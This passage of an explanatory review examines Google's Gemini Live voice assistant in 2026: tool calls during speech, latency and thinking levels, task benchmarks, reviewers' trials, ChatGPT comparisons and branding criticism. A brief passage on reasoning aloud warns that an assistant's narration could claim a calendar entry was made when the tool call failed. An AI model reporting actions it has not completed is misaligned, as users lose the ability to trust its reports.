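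Barlow may have used "background" to mean that the new model could keep talking while it used a tool. The claim makes more sense read that way, because the developer version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live went silent during tool use.

### From a spoken request to a calendar entry

Suppose the traveller asks, "Can you find Maria's email about the concert and put it in my calendar?" The model can't open the inbox or change the calendar itself, so at the start of the session the app gives it a list of functions, with a description of each one and the details it needs. In this example, one function might search email and another might create calendar events.

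1. The model recognises that the date isn't in the conversation and that the email search could find it.
2. It issues a function call as text rather than speech: search_email(sender: "Maria", topic: "concert"). The call has an identification number.
3. The app runs the search and returns the result under the same number. The concert is on 18 December at 19:30.
4. The model uses this result in a second call: create_event(title: "Concert", date: "18 December", time: "19:30").
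5. The app creates the event and reports success, and the model tells the traveller.

Each step can go wrong even if the conversation sounds natural. The model might hear "Maria" as "Marina" and search for the wrong sender, or confuse the date Maria sent the email with the date of the concert. It could also announce the calendar entry before the app confirms it.

If the search takes 4 seconds and the calendar entry takes 2, a model that stops talking during function calls leaves the traveller in silence for at least 6 seconds, long enough for many people to wonder whether the assistant had heard them. A model that keeps talking during the calls can tell the traveller it is looking for the email and answer another question in the meantime. The two calls still take 6 seconds in total, because the calendar entry needs the date from the search.

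Running calls in parallel saves time only if they don't depend on each other. Suppose the traveller also asks whether the train is on time, which takes 3 seconds to look up:

one call after another = 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 seconds

train lookup in parallel = the longer of (4 + 2) and 3 = 6 seconds

A model that keeps talking while it runs a task has to choose when to mention the result. It can break off its current sentence, wait for a pause or hold the result until the user asks. It should interrupt itself if a lookup shows that the user is on the wrong train, but it can wait to confirm a calendar entry.

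### When the user changes the request

People often correct or add to a request while the assistant is working on it. How the assistant should respond depends on what they say and how much of the work it has done.

| What the traveller says | State of the work | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| "No, I meant the rehearsal" | The email search is running | Cancel the search and start a new one |
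| "No, I meant the rehearsal" | The concert is already in the calendar | Find the rehearsal date and replace the entry |
| "And remind me an hour before" | The email search is running | Let the search continue and add a reminder to the event |
| "How long until we arrive?" | The email search is running | Answer the question and let the search continue |

In the first case, the old search result may still arrive after the traveller changes the request. The app or the model can use the identification number to match that result to the cancelled call and ignore it. Without this check, the assistant could still add the concert to the calendar.

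If the concert is already in the calendar, cancelling the original call no longer helps. The model has to keep track of the entry it created and make another call to change or delete it. If it started again instead, the traveller would be left with the unwanted event as well as the new one.

The last two cases are difficult because, according to Google's documentation, the Live API discards pending calls when the user interrupts. If the traveller asked for the reminder while the assistant was still speaking, the interruption could cancel the email search the traveller still wanted. The model would then have to detect the cancellation and repeat the search. To handle background tasks well, the system therefore needs to control stopping the speech and stopping the task separately.

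### What Google added on 26 August

The four features that Joshi announced on the day of Barlow's article let Gemini Live do more during a conversation, though most of their functions already existed. The Next Web (2026) noted that Spark and Daily Brief had both arrived in May and only the voice access was new. According to 9to5Google, Personal Intelligence brought Gemini Live into line with text chat.

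| Feature | Example from Google | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail by voice | "Any new emails?" | Searches, summarises, stars, archives or deletes messages |
| Daily Brief | "What's my daily brief?" | Combines important updates from Gmail and Calendar into a spoken summary |
| Personal Intelligence | A question about a restaurant from last summer's trip to New York | Draws on past chats and on apps such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube |
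| Spark | A weekly meal plan with a grocery list | Carries out tasks with several steps in Docs, Sheets, Drive and on the web |

Of the four, only Spark clearly works in the background. It can work on a job for days or weeks, even when the user has closed the app. It can also turn a long, disorganised spoken account of an idea into an outline in Google Docs. People who ask for new emails or the name of a restaurant want the answer straight away, so there is little reason to change the subject during the search.

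This feature probably didn't depend on a new voice model, because handing a job to Spark takes much less time than doing it. The voice model needs to make only one short call, since Spark can accept the job immediately and finish it later. Even a model that goes silent during function calls would pause only briefly.

One of Joshi's examples is similar to the traveller's request. A user making coffee hears the morning's schedule and learns that school newsletters and sports schedules are in the inbox. The user asks Gemini to turn the event invitations in those emails into family calendar events that include driving times. Gemini passes the job to Spark while the user finishes getting ready.

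The job may not run entirely on its own, though. According to Pulse 2.0's *Google Workspace*, Google designed Spark to ask for confirmation before high-stakes actions, such as adding calendar events. If that rule applies to jobs from Gemini Live, Spark would have to wait for the user to approve the events. That would be less convenient, but the user could catch a wrong date before the rest of the family relies on it.

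Joshi also promised that users would never need to work out which tool to use. But 何, in a Taiwanese summary of Barlow's article, relayed the concern that separate names and icons for features such as Spark and Daily Brief could make people stop to think about which one they need. Users can avoid the icons by speaking a request, but the subscription limits bring back some of the problem. Someone who can't use Spark would probably have to ask for the emails first and then for each calendar entry, and would need to know why the single request didn't work.

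Settings can cause similar confusion. Android Authority told readers to turn on memory and connected apps in the Personal Intelligence settings before using the new features. If Gemini Live can't find an email, the cause may therefore be a setting rather than the voice model.

### Reasoning aloud

Slow tools are only one cause of silence. A model also needs time to reason, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live developers had to choose between a quick assistant and a careful one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* gives results from Artificial Analysis on Big Bench Audio, a test with 1,000 audio recordings:

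| Thinking level | Score | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 70.5% | 0.96 s |
| High | 95.9% | 2.98 s |

Two more seconds of thinking eliminated about six of every seven mistakes, but that delay before every reply would make an ordinary conversation tiresome.

Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which came to Gemini Live in September, can talk while it reasons. Google DeepMind writes that it "thinks and narrates its progress in real time", and recommends it for difficult tasks with several steps. The standard Gemini 3.8 Live is for services that handle many conversations and need to keep costs low.

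If the traveller asks for the cheapest way home after the concert, the assistant might first say that it is checking trains after 22:00. It could then mention that the last direct train leaves too early and keep looking for a connection. These updates fill the silence and let the traveller correct a wrong assumption. If the concert ends at 21:00, the traveller can say so before the assistant finishes checking the wrong trains.

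Google DeepMind's description fits at least two designs. A single model could alternate between reasoning and speech, or one model could talk while another reasons, as in OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.

In the Artificial Analysis tests, Extended Thinking started to speak in less than half the time Gemini 3.1 Flash Live needed at high thinking. That doesn't show that the model reasons faster, because an assistant that narrates its work can begin with "Let me look at the trains" and may not give the first useful fact until several seconds later.

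The narration isn't a reliable record of completed work either. The model generates it like any other speech, so it could say that the concert is in the calendar when the tool call has failed. An app can reduce this risk by instructing the model to confirm an action only after the tool reports success.

The ability to handle background tasks while speaking, which Google DeepMind advertises for the 3.8 generation, probably reached Gemini Live users with Extended Thinking.

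Gemini 4 Live, the December model, has a built-in option for high thinking on tasks with several steps, according to TestingCatalog. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live already had adjustable thinking, but users no longer wait through two seconds of silence when thinking is set to high. Artificial Analysis measured the new model's 0.39-second start with the high setting on.

When a request needs several tools, Gemini 4 Live acknowledges it at once and keeps talking while the tools run in parallel. The quick start may then be little more than the acknowledgement. The traveller would know sooner that the assistant had heard the question about the concert, but the email search would take as long as before.

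Google charges developers the same rates for Gemini 4 Live as for Gemini 3.8 Live, but high thinking may make a conversation more expensive because longer reasoning usually generates more tokens. A developer might therefore turn it on for a service that rebooks flights but not for one that only gives opening hours.

### How often do the tasks succeed?

Google has published results from two tests of how well its voice models carry out tasks. The first, ComplexFuncBench Audio, uses requests that need several function calls and set conditions the calls must meet. For example, a user might ask for a flight below a certain price and then a hotel for the night of arrival, so the hotel search depends on which flight is found. Google ran this test on its own models, using written requests converted to audio. The second test is Tau Voice v2, for which Google reported scores when it released Gemini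 4 Live.

| Test | Model | Score | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (September 2025), high thinking | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (December 2025), high thinking | 71.5% | 28.5% |
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| Tau Voice v2 | Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.1% | 34.9% |
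| Tau Voice v2 | Gemini 4 Live, high thinking | 79.6% | 20.4% |

The scores from the two tests aren't comparable, so the table doesn't show that Gemini 3.8 Live was worse with tools than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

On ComplexFuncBench Audio, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live made about a third as many errors as the model it replaced. This is strong evidence of progress because all three models tested used the high thinking setting. Wu and Ding wrote that the new model led the test, but Google DeepMind's model card compares it only with earlier Google models, which doesn't establish a lead over competitors.

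The 90.8% may be too optimistic for Gemini Live, which may have used a lower thinking level. The test requests also began as finished text. A real user might hesitate, mumble a name or change the date mid-sentence, any of which could put a wrong detail into a function call. The test measures only whether the model makes the right calls, so it doesn't show whether the model can hold a conversation while they run.

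It also matters whether a score counts single calls or whole requests. If a model gets each call right 90.8% of the time and a task needs three calls in a row, all three succeed in only about 75% of cases:

0.908 × 0.908 × 0.908 ≈ 0.75

A score for whole requests already includes this effect.

On Tau Voice v2, Gemini 4 Live with high thinking failed about 40% less often than the standard Gemini 3.8 Live, which scored 65.1%. Gemini Live users may have noticed a smaller improvement, because they previously had Extended Thinking. Some of the gain could come from comparing a model that reasons at length with one built for quick answers. The higher score applies to the app only if Gemini Live uses high thinking.

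Even at 79.6%, about one task in five fails. If failures are independent, the assistant would have about a 32% chance of getting five tasks as hard as those in the test all right (0.796⁵), compared with about 12% for Gemini 3.8 Live. Many everyday requests are easier than the test tasks. Setting a reminder, for example, may take only one call, and the user can hear immediately whether the assistant understood the time.

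A percentage doesn't show how much harm a failure does. If the assistant can't find Maria's email and admits it, the traveller loses a few seconds and can look for it themselves. If it enters the wrong date and confidently confirms it, the traveller may miss the concert. The second kind of mistake is easier to overlook when the assistant works in the background, because the user is talking or thinking about something else. So it is worth asking the assistant to read back the date, time and place, especially before it contacts other people or spends money.

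## How did reviewers judge the voice experience?

Reviewers who used Gemini Live in 2026 liked much about it, particularly how it handled mixed languages. Several of the faults they reported came from the software around the voice model, so a new model would not have fixed them. Much of the other coverage, including TechRadar's 26 August article, reported Google's account of its models instead of a writer's own experience.

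### From Google's claim to TechRadar's headline

TechRadar's headline said that Gemini Live could "finally handle interruptions". In the article, Barlow wrote that the new model "will be better", citing Google's judgement rather than a test result. Barlow's own praise was for the existing Gemini Live, which ran on the older model.

The headline therefore presented a company's promise as something already achieved. It also replaced "better" with "finally", implying that interruptions had not worked before. Editors often write headlines, so Barlow may not have chosen the word.

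TechRadar's own coverage from August 2024 contradicts the word "finally". Eric Hal Schwartz's *Google Gemini Live is the first AI that almost encourages you to be rude* presented the freedom to interrupt as the new product's main attraction.

A more generous reading is that Gemini Live could finally handle interruptions well. People had complained from the start that the assistant talked too much. The Verge's *Using Gemini Live was faster than Google, but also more awkward* (2024) describes a reporter whose car lost all its sound on a road trip. Gemini Live gave the reporter a working solution in about 15 seconds, compared with at least five minutes to find one through Google, but then kept talking.

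TechRadar wasn't the first site to say Google had fixed a problem with Gemini Live. On 26 March 2026, the day Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Chrome Unboxed published *Google just fixed the biggest issue I’ve had with Gemini Live conversations* (Humphrey, 2026). Five months later, TechRadar's headline began with the same four words. The two writers may have had different problems in mind, but both sites declared a problem fixed on the day of the news, when few people could have used the new model for long.

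In early 2025 Google promised that an earlier update would improve conversation and the understanding of accents. In *Free Gemini Live update brings better conversation skills and understanding of accents*, Barlow describes testing this by speaking Spanish. Gemini Live eventually translated some of the words, and Barlow suspected that the pronunciation was to blame for the rest. Barlow found it "hard to pinpoint exactly what had changed".

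Barlow then asked Gemini Live when it was last updated, and it answered February 2025. That is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible date without any record of its own release. Users in late August 2026 therefore could not have determined whether they had the new model by asking it.

A few casual conversations rarely reveal the difference between two models anyway. In an invented example, the old model mishandles one interruption in five and the new one mishandles one in twenty. A reviewer interrupts each of them five times:

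chance of seeing no mistake from the old model = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

chance of seeing at least one mistake from the new model = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The new model makes a quarter as many mistakes, but a third of such reviewers would find nothing wrong with the old one.

Other launch-day reports differ mainly in how clearly they attribute claims to Google. Android Authority's report on the new features of 26 August said the assistant "just got a lot better at doing things for you". Its examples, such as a week of vegetarian dinners with a grocery list, came from Google, as did the figure that 63% of Gemini users talk to the assistant aloud. That figure doesn't show how many of them use Gemini Live. When the 3.8 models came out in September, Li kept Google's phrase "most advanced live dialogue models yet" in quotation marks. McNeal wrote in December that Gemini 4 Live and its translation model "are said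 to be" much faster. These reports are useful for dates and subscription rules but contain no independent judgement of how the assistant behaves.

### What regular users found in the summer

Brady Snyder's Android Central review, *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot*, covers the redesigned Gemini Live about four weeks after the May update. Snyder had thought of it as something of a party trick and used it occasionally, mainly when a question needed the camera or the screen. It had helped with ailing plants and rearranging an apartment. After the redesign, it replaced typed chat for Snyder's everyday questions.

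Snyder liked the new version for its screen rather than its voice. The old version filled the display with a moving waveform, and users had to end the conversation to read or copy an answer. The new one shows the words while the assistant speaks. Snyder could ask for a picture and request changes in the same conversation, or export an answer to Google Docs or a Gmail draft. Snyder reported no failures in Gemini Live but did not say how many conversations the review covered.

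In the review, Snyder describes interrupting the assistant with a tap, after which a transcript of the answer appears. A tap doesn't require the assistant to recognise a spoken interruption, which is the difficult part. The review therefore shows that the new screen made interruptions more useful, but it doesn't establish how well the assistant responded to spoken ones.

Rita El Khoury had used Gemini Live since its launch, for example while cooking, before trying it on Android Auto in a rental car in Romania. Android Auto puts apps from the driver's phone on the dashboard screen. The full title of El Khoury's review calls the combination brilliant and "very broken" (Android Authority's *Gemini Live on Android Auto is brilliant* (2026)).

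Gemini Live understood everything when El Khoury mixed English, French, Spanish and Arabic. El Khoury switched languages mid-sentence, asked one question in English and the next in French, and dropped a single Arabic word into an English sentence, but didn't count the attempts. The review appeared on 2 July, almost eight weeks before TechRadar presented better handling of mixed languages as news.

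The conversations were useful too. On the way to a salt mine, El Khoury asked Gemini Live what else there was to do nearby, and it suggested a one-hour hike. After discussing the distance, terrain and weather with it, El Khoury decided to go, without having had to stop and search.

But the problems in the car outweighed these advantages, in El Khoury's view:

- Every spoken direction from Google Maps ended the conversation. El Khoury had to start Gemini Live again and try to bring it back to the subject.
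- It worked with a Pixel 10 Pro XL but did not register a word when a Pixel 7 Pro was connected. Restarting the phone and clearing the app's data didn't help.
- Dozens of phrases such as "Stop" and "I'm done" failed to end the conversation, so the driver had to reach for a button.
- It knew little about El Khoury's calendar and could not control smart devices at home.

The first fault is also a failure to handle an interruption, in this case from another app. A person would wait for the direction and then carry on. Gemini Live could do the same only if the app kept the session open, or at least restored it afterwards. Better turn-taking by the model would not help. The missing stop command also looks like a gap in the product rather than a failure to understand speech, because the same words worked on El Khoury's Google smart speakers.

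El Khoury thought the car version resembled the Gemini Live of 2025, so it may have lagged behind the phone app. El Khoury couldn't end a conversation by voice in the car or on a phone, but the car version's other faults do not show how Gemini Live behaved on phones that summer.

### A trial in September

The technology blog Android Police published a trial around the time the 3.8 models arrived. Slashdot's *How Believable is Google's New 'Live Avatar' Capability?* (2026) quotes the trial at length. That report, dated 25 September, covers an animated face that Google had begun offering to businesses for Gemini 3.8 Live. The tester probably used Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, or its predecessor if the conversation took place before 15 September.

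When the tester spoke faster, Gemini Live answered faster. It followed changes of language, even several in one sentence. When the tester asked what "T-O-P-G-3-3-K" spelled, it immediately answered that this was "Top Geek" with a 3 in place of a reversed E. This is a single example, but it required the model to recognise the letters and digits by ear and then work out that the 3s stood for Es.

El Khoury had found the same language ability in July, and neither reviewer reported a mistake. Their trials are good evidence that Gemini Live could follow sentences that mixed languages, but they can't show that the September model did it better. To find an improvement, a reviewer would need to test sentences that the old model got wrong.

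The tester was nonetheless disappointed. They found the conversation fast and responsive, but wrote that "at no point did it feel like talking to another human being" and that at best it resembled a call to technical support. This complaint is about companionship, and smoother interruptions might not change it. It may also help explain why participants in Artificial Analysis's blind comparisons did not consistently prefer the models with the best turn-taking scores.

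### Comparisons with ChatGPT

In the older comparisons, Gemini Live usually lost to ChatGPT because of its answers, not its turn-taking. Calvin Wankhede used it extensively on a phone in November 2025 and described two failures in Android Authority's *I tried to love Gemini Live ahead of its Google Home debut* (2025).

When Wankhede asked what to expect from the next iPad mini and whether to wait for it, Gemini Live described the model already on sale. It made the same mistake with a question about a rumoured series of NVIDIA graphics cards. When Wankhede pressed it, the assistant switched to an unrelated product and said it was expected in "mid-to-late July 2025", which was already months in the past.

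ChatGPT gave more useful answers to both questions. It played a short chime, took a second or two to search the web, and listed its sources in the transcript. Wankhede preferred this delay to instant answers that were often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's text models, answered the iPad question accurately when Wankhede typed it, so the voice assistant had apparently failed to search when it should have.

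Google replaced Gemini Live's voice model twice between that review and TechRadar's article, so the two failures are weak evidence of how it performed in August 2026. They do show a weakness of turn-taking benchmarks, because an assistant could do well on them by stopping and resuming at the right times and still describe the wrong iPad.

Amanda Caswell gave Gemini Live and ChatGPT the same five tasks in the Tom's Guide article *I challenged Gemini Live vs ChatGPT in 5 voice challenges*, published no later than March 2026.

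| Task | Gemini Live | ChatGPT | Caswell's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a family trip to Boston and remember the user's name | Remembered the name, gave general suggestions | Remembered the name, gave more original suggestions | ChatGPT |
| Explain how AI companions might affect society | Vague | Concrete examples of benefits and harms | ChatGPT |
| Sell a latte in the style of a young barista | Short, natural and funny | Long and too polished | Gemini Live |
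| Look at old bananas through the camera and suggest uses | Suggested smoothies again after hearing that other ingredients were scarce | Suggested blending them with ice and water | ChatGPT |
| Write and sing a bedtime song | Worked on it line by line with the user | Wrote and sang it quickly | Tie |

Caswell describes one conversation per task, and the choice of winners depends partly on taste. Only the banana task used the camera, and both assistants identified the bananas, so it didn't show which had better vision. Gemini Live's mistake was ignoring what the user had just said about ingredients.

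ChatGPT won Caswell's comparison but handled an accidental interruption badly. When Caswell put the phone down during an answer, ChatGPT stopped and asked what else it could help with. It did not resume the answer when told to continue, and Caswell had to repeat the question. The noise of the phone on the table had probably triggered its speech detection, as a cough can.

OpenAI's full-duplex voice models of July 2026 changed the comparison again. At launch, they relied on the text model GPT-5.5 for difficult questions, according to OpenAI. Android Authority wrote that ChatGPT now seemed to have "the upper hand" over Gemini Live, but it based this on OpenAI's own demonstrations, which can leave out failures that reviewers would encounter.

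Android Authority counted the display of visual results in ChatGPT's favour, but this reason was already doubtful because Snyder had watched Gemini Live show generated pictures in June. Its other reason was that Gemini Live couldn't delegate work to another model. That was true until 26 August, when Google connected Gemini Live to Spark, but only for some subscribers in the United States.

By late September, Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice were competing on how they sounded. Wankhede (2026) wrote in *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice*, for Engadget, that both spoke more naturally than before. Ten months earlier, the same reviewer had doubted whether Gemini Live was worth paying for.

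### Does Gemini have too many names?

Some critics were more concerned about how many options users had to choose from before speaking than about the voice itself. 何 reported this criticism together with Barlow's article but attributed it only to "foreign media". It almost certainly came from TechCrunch, another American site, rather than from Barlow. A fuller version by Сизов (2026), *Gemini від Google має проблеми з брендингом* ("Google's Gemini has branding problems"), appeared in Ukraine a day later with a TechCrunch picture and a link to the site.

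Google wrote in its announcement of the August features that users shouldn't have to guess whether a task needs Spark, Daily Brief or a quick inbox search. One critic agrees and finds it absurd that Google gave these functions separate brands and the app separate icons for chat, Spark and Daily Brief. The critic considers Spark one of the most useful parts of Gemini, but thinks people should be able to type a request and let the assistant decide whether it needs an agent.

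Daily Brief gets harsher criticism for mixing urgent matters with reminders of old Google searches. Someone who once looked up college scholarships or animal rescue may find it creepy when an assistant brings up those topics again. Hearing the reminders aloud could be worse, since other people in the room can hear them too.

The critic concedes that Google's rivals have the same problem. Users of Anthropic's Claude choose between Chat and Cowork, and ChatGPT users choose between Chat and Work. 何 also quotes the technology investor Justine Moore, who thinks people want a contact they can message like a friend, not another app to open.

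Two critics who find Gemini confusing disagree on whom Google should imitate. ETtoday's *Gemini功能太多出現反效果* (2026) holds up Apple as the better example because Apple puts AI into familiar tools such as Photos and Spotlight search. Singh (2026), in *Here's how I'd fix Google's AI branding*, blames Apple's influence for the confusion, saying Google copied Apple's habit of giving every feature its own name.

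Gemini Live is the best counterexample to their argument. According to the announcement quoted by 9to5Google, it works across these tools "in a single, unbroken conversation". A user can ask for new emails and then have Spark maintain a weekly meal plan, Joshi's example, without opening another part of the app.

This works only if Gemini Live chooses the right tool, and Google gave no figures for how often it does. When it chooses the wrong one, users can ask for Spark if they know the name. Removing buttons can also make features harder to find. Snyder had this complaint about the redesigned chat screen, which put tools and attachments into one menu.

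Google soon made a partial concession. Li (2026) reports in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google was combining Spark with the main Gemini chat in mid-October, less than seven weeks after the August announcement.
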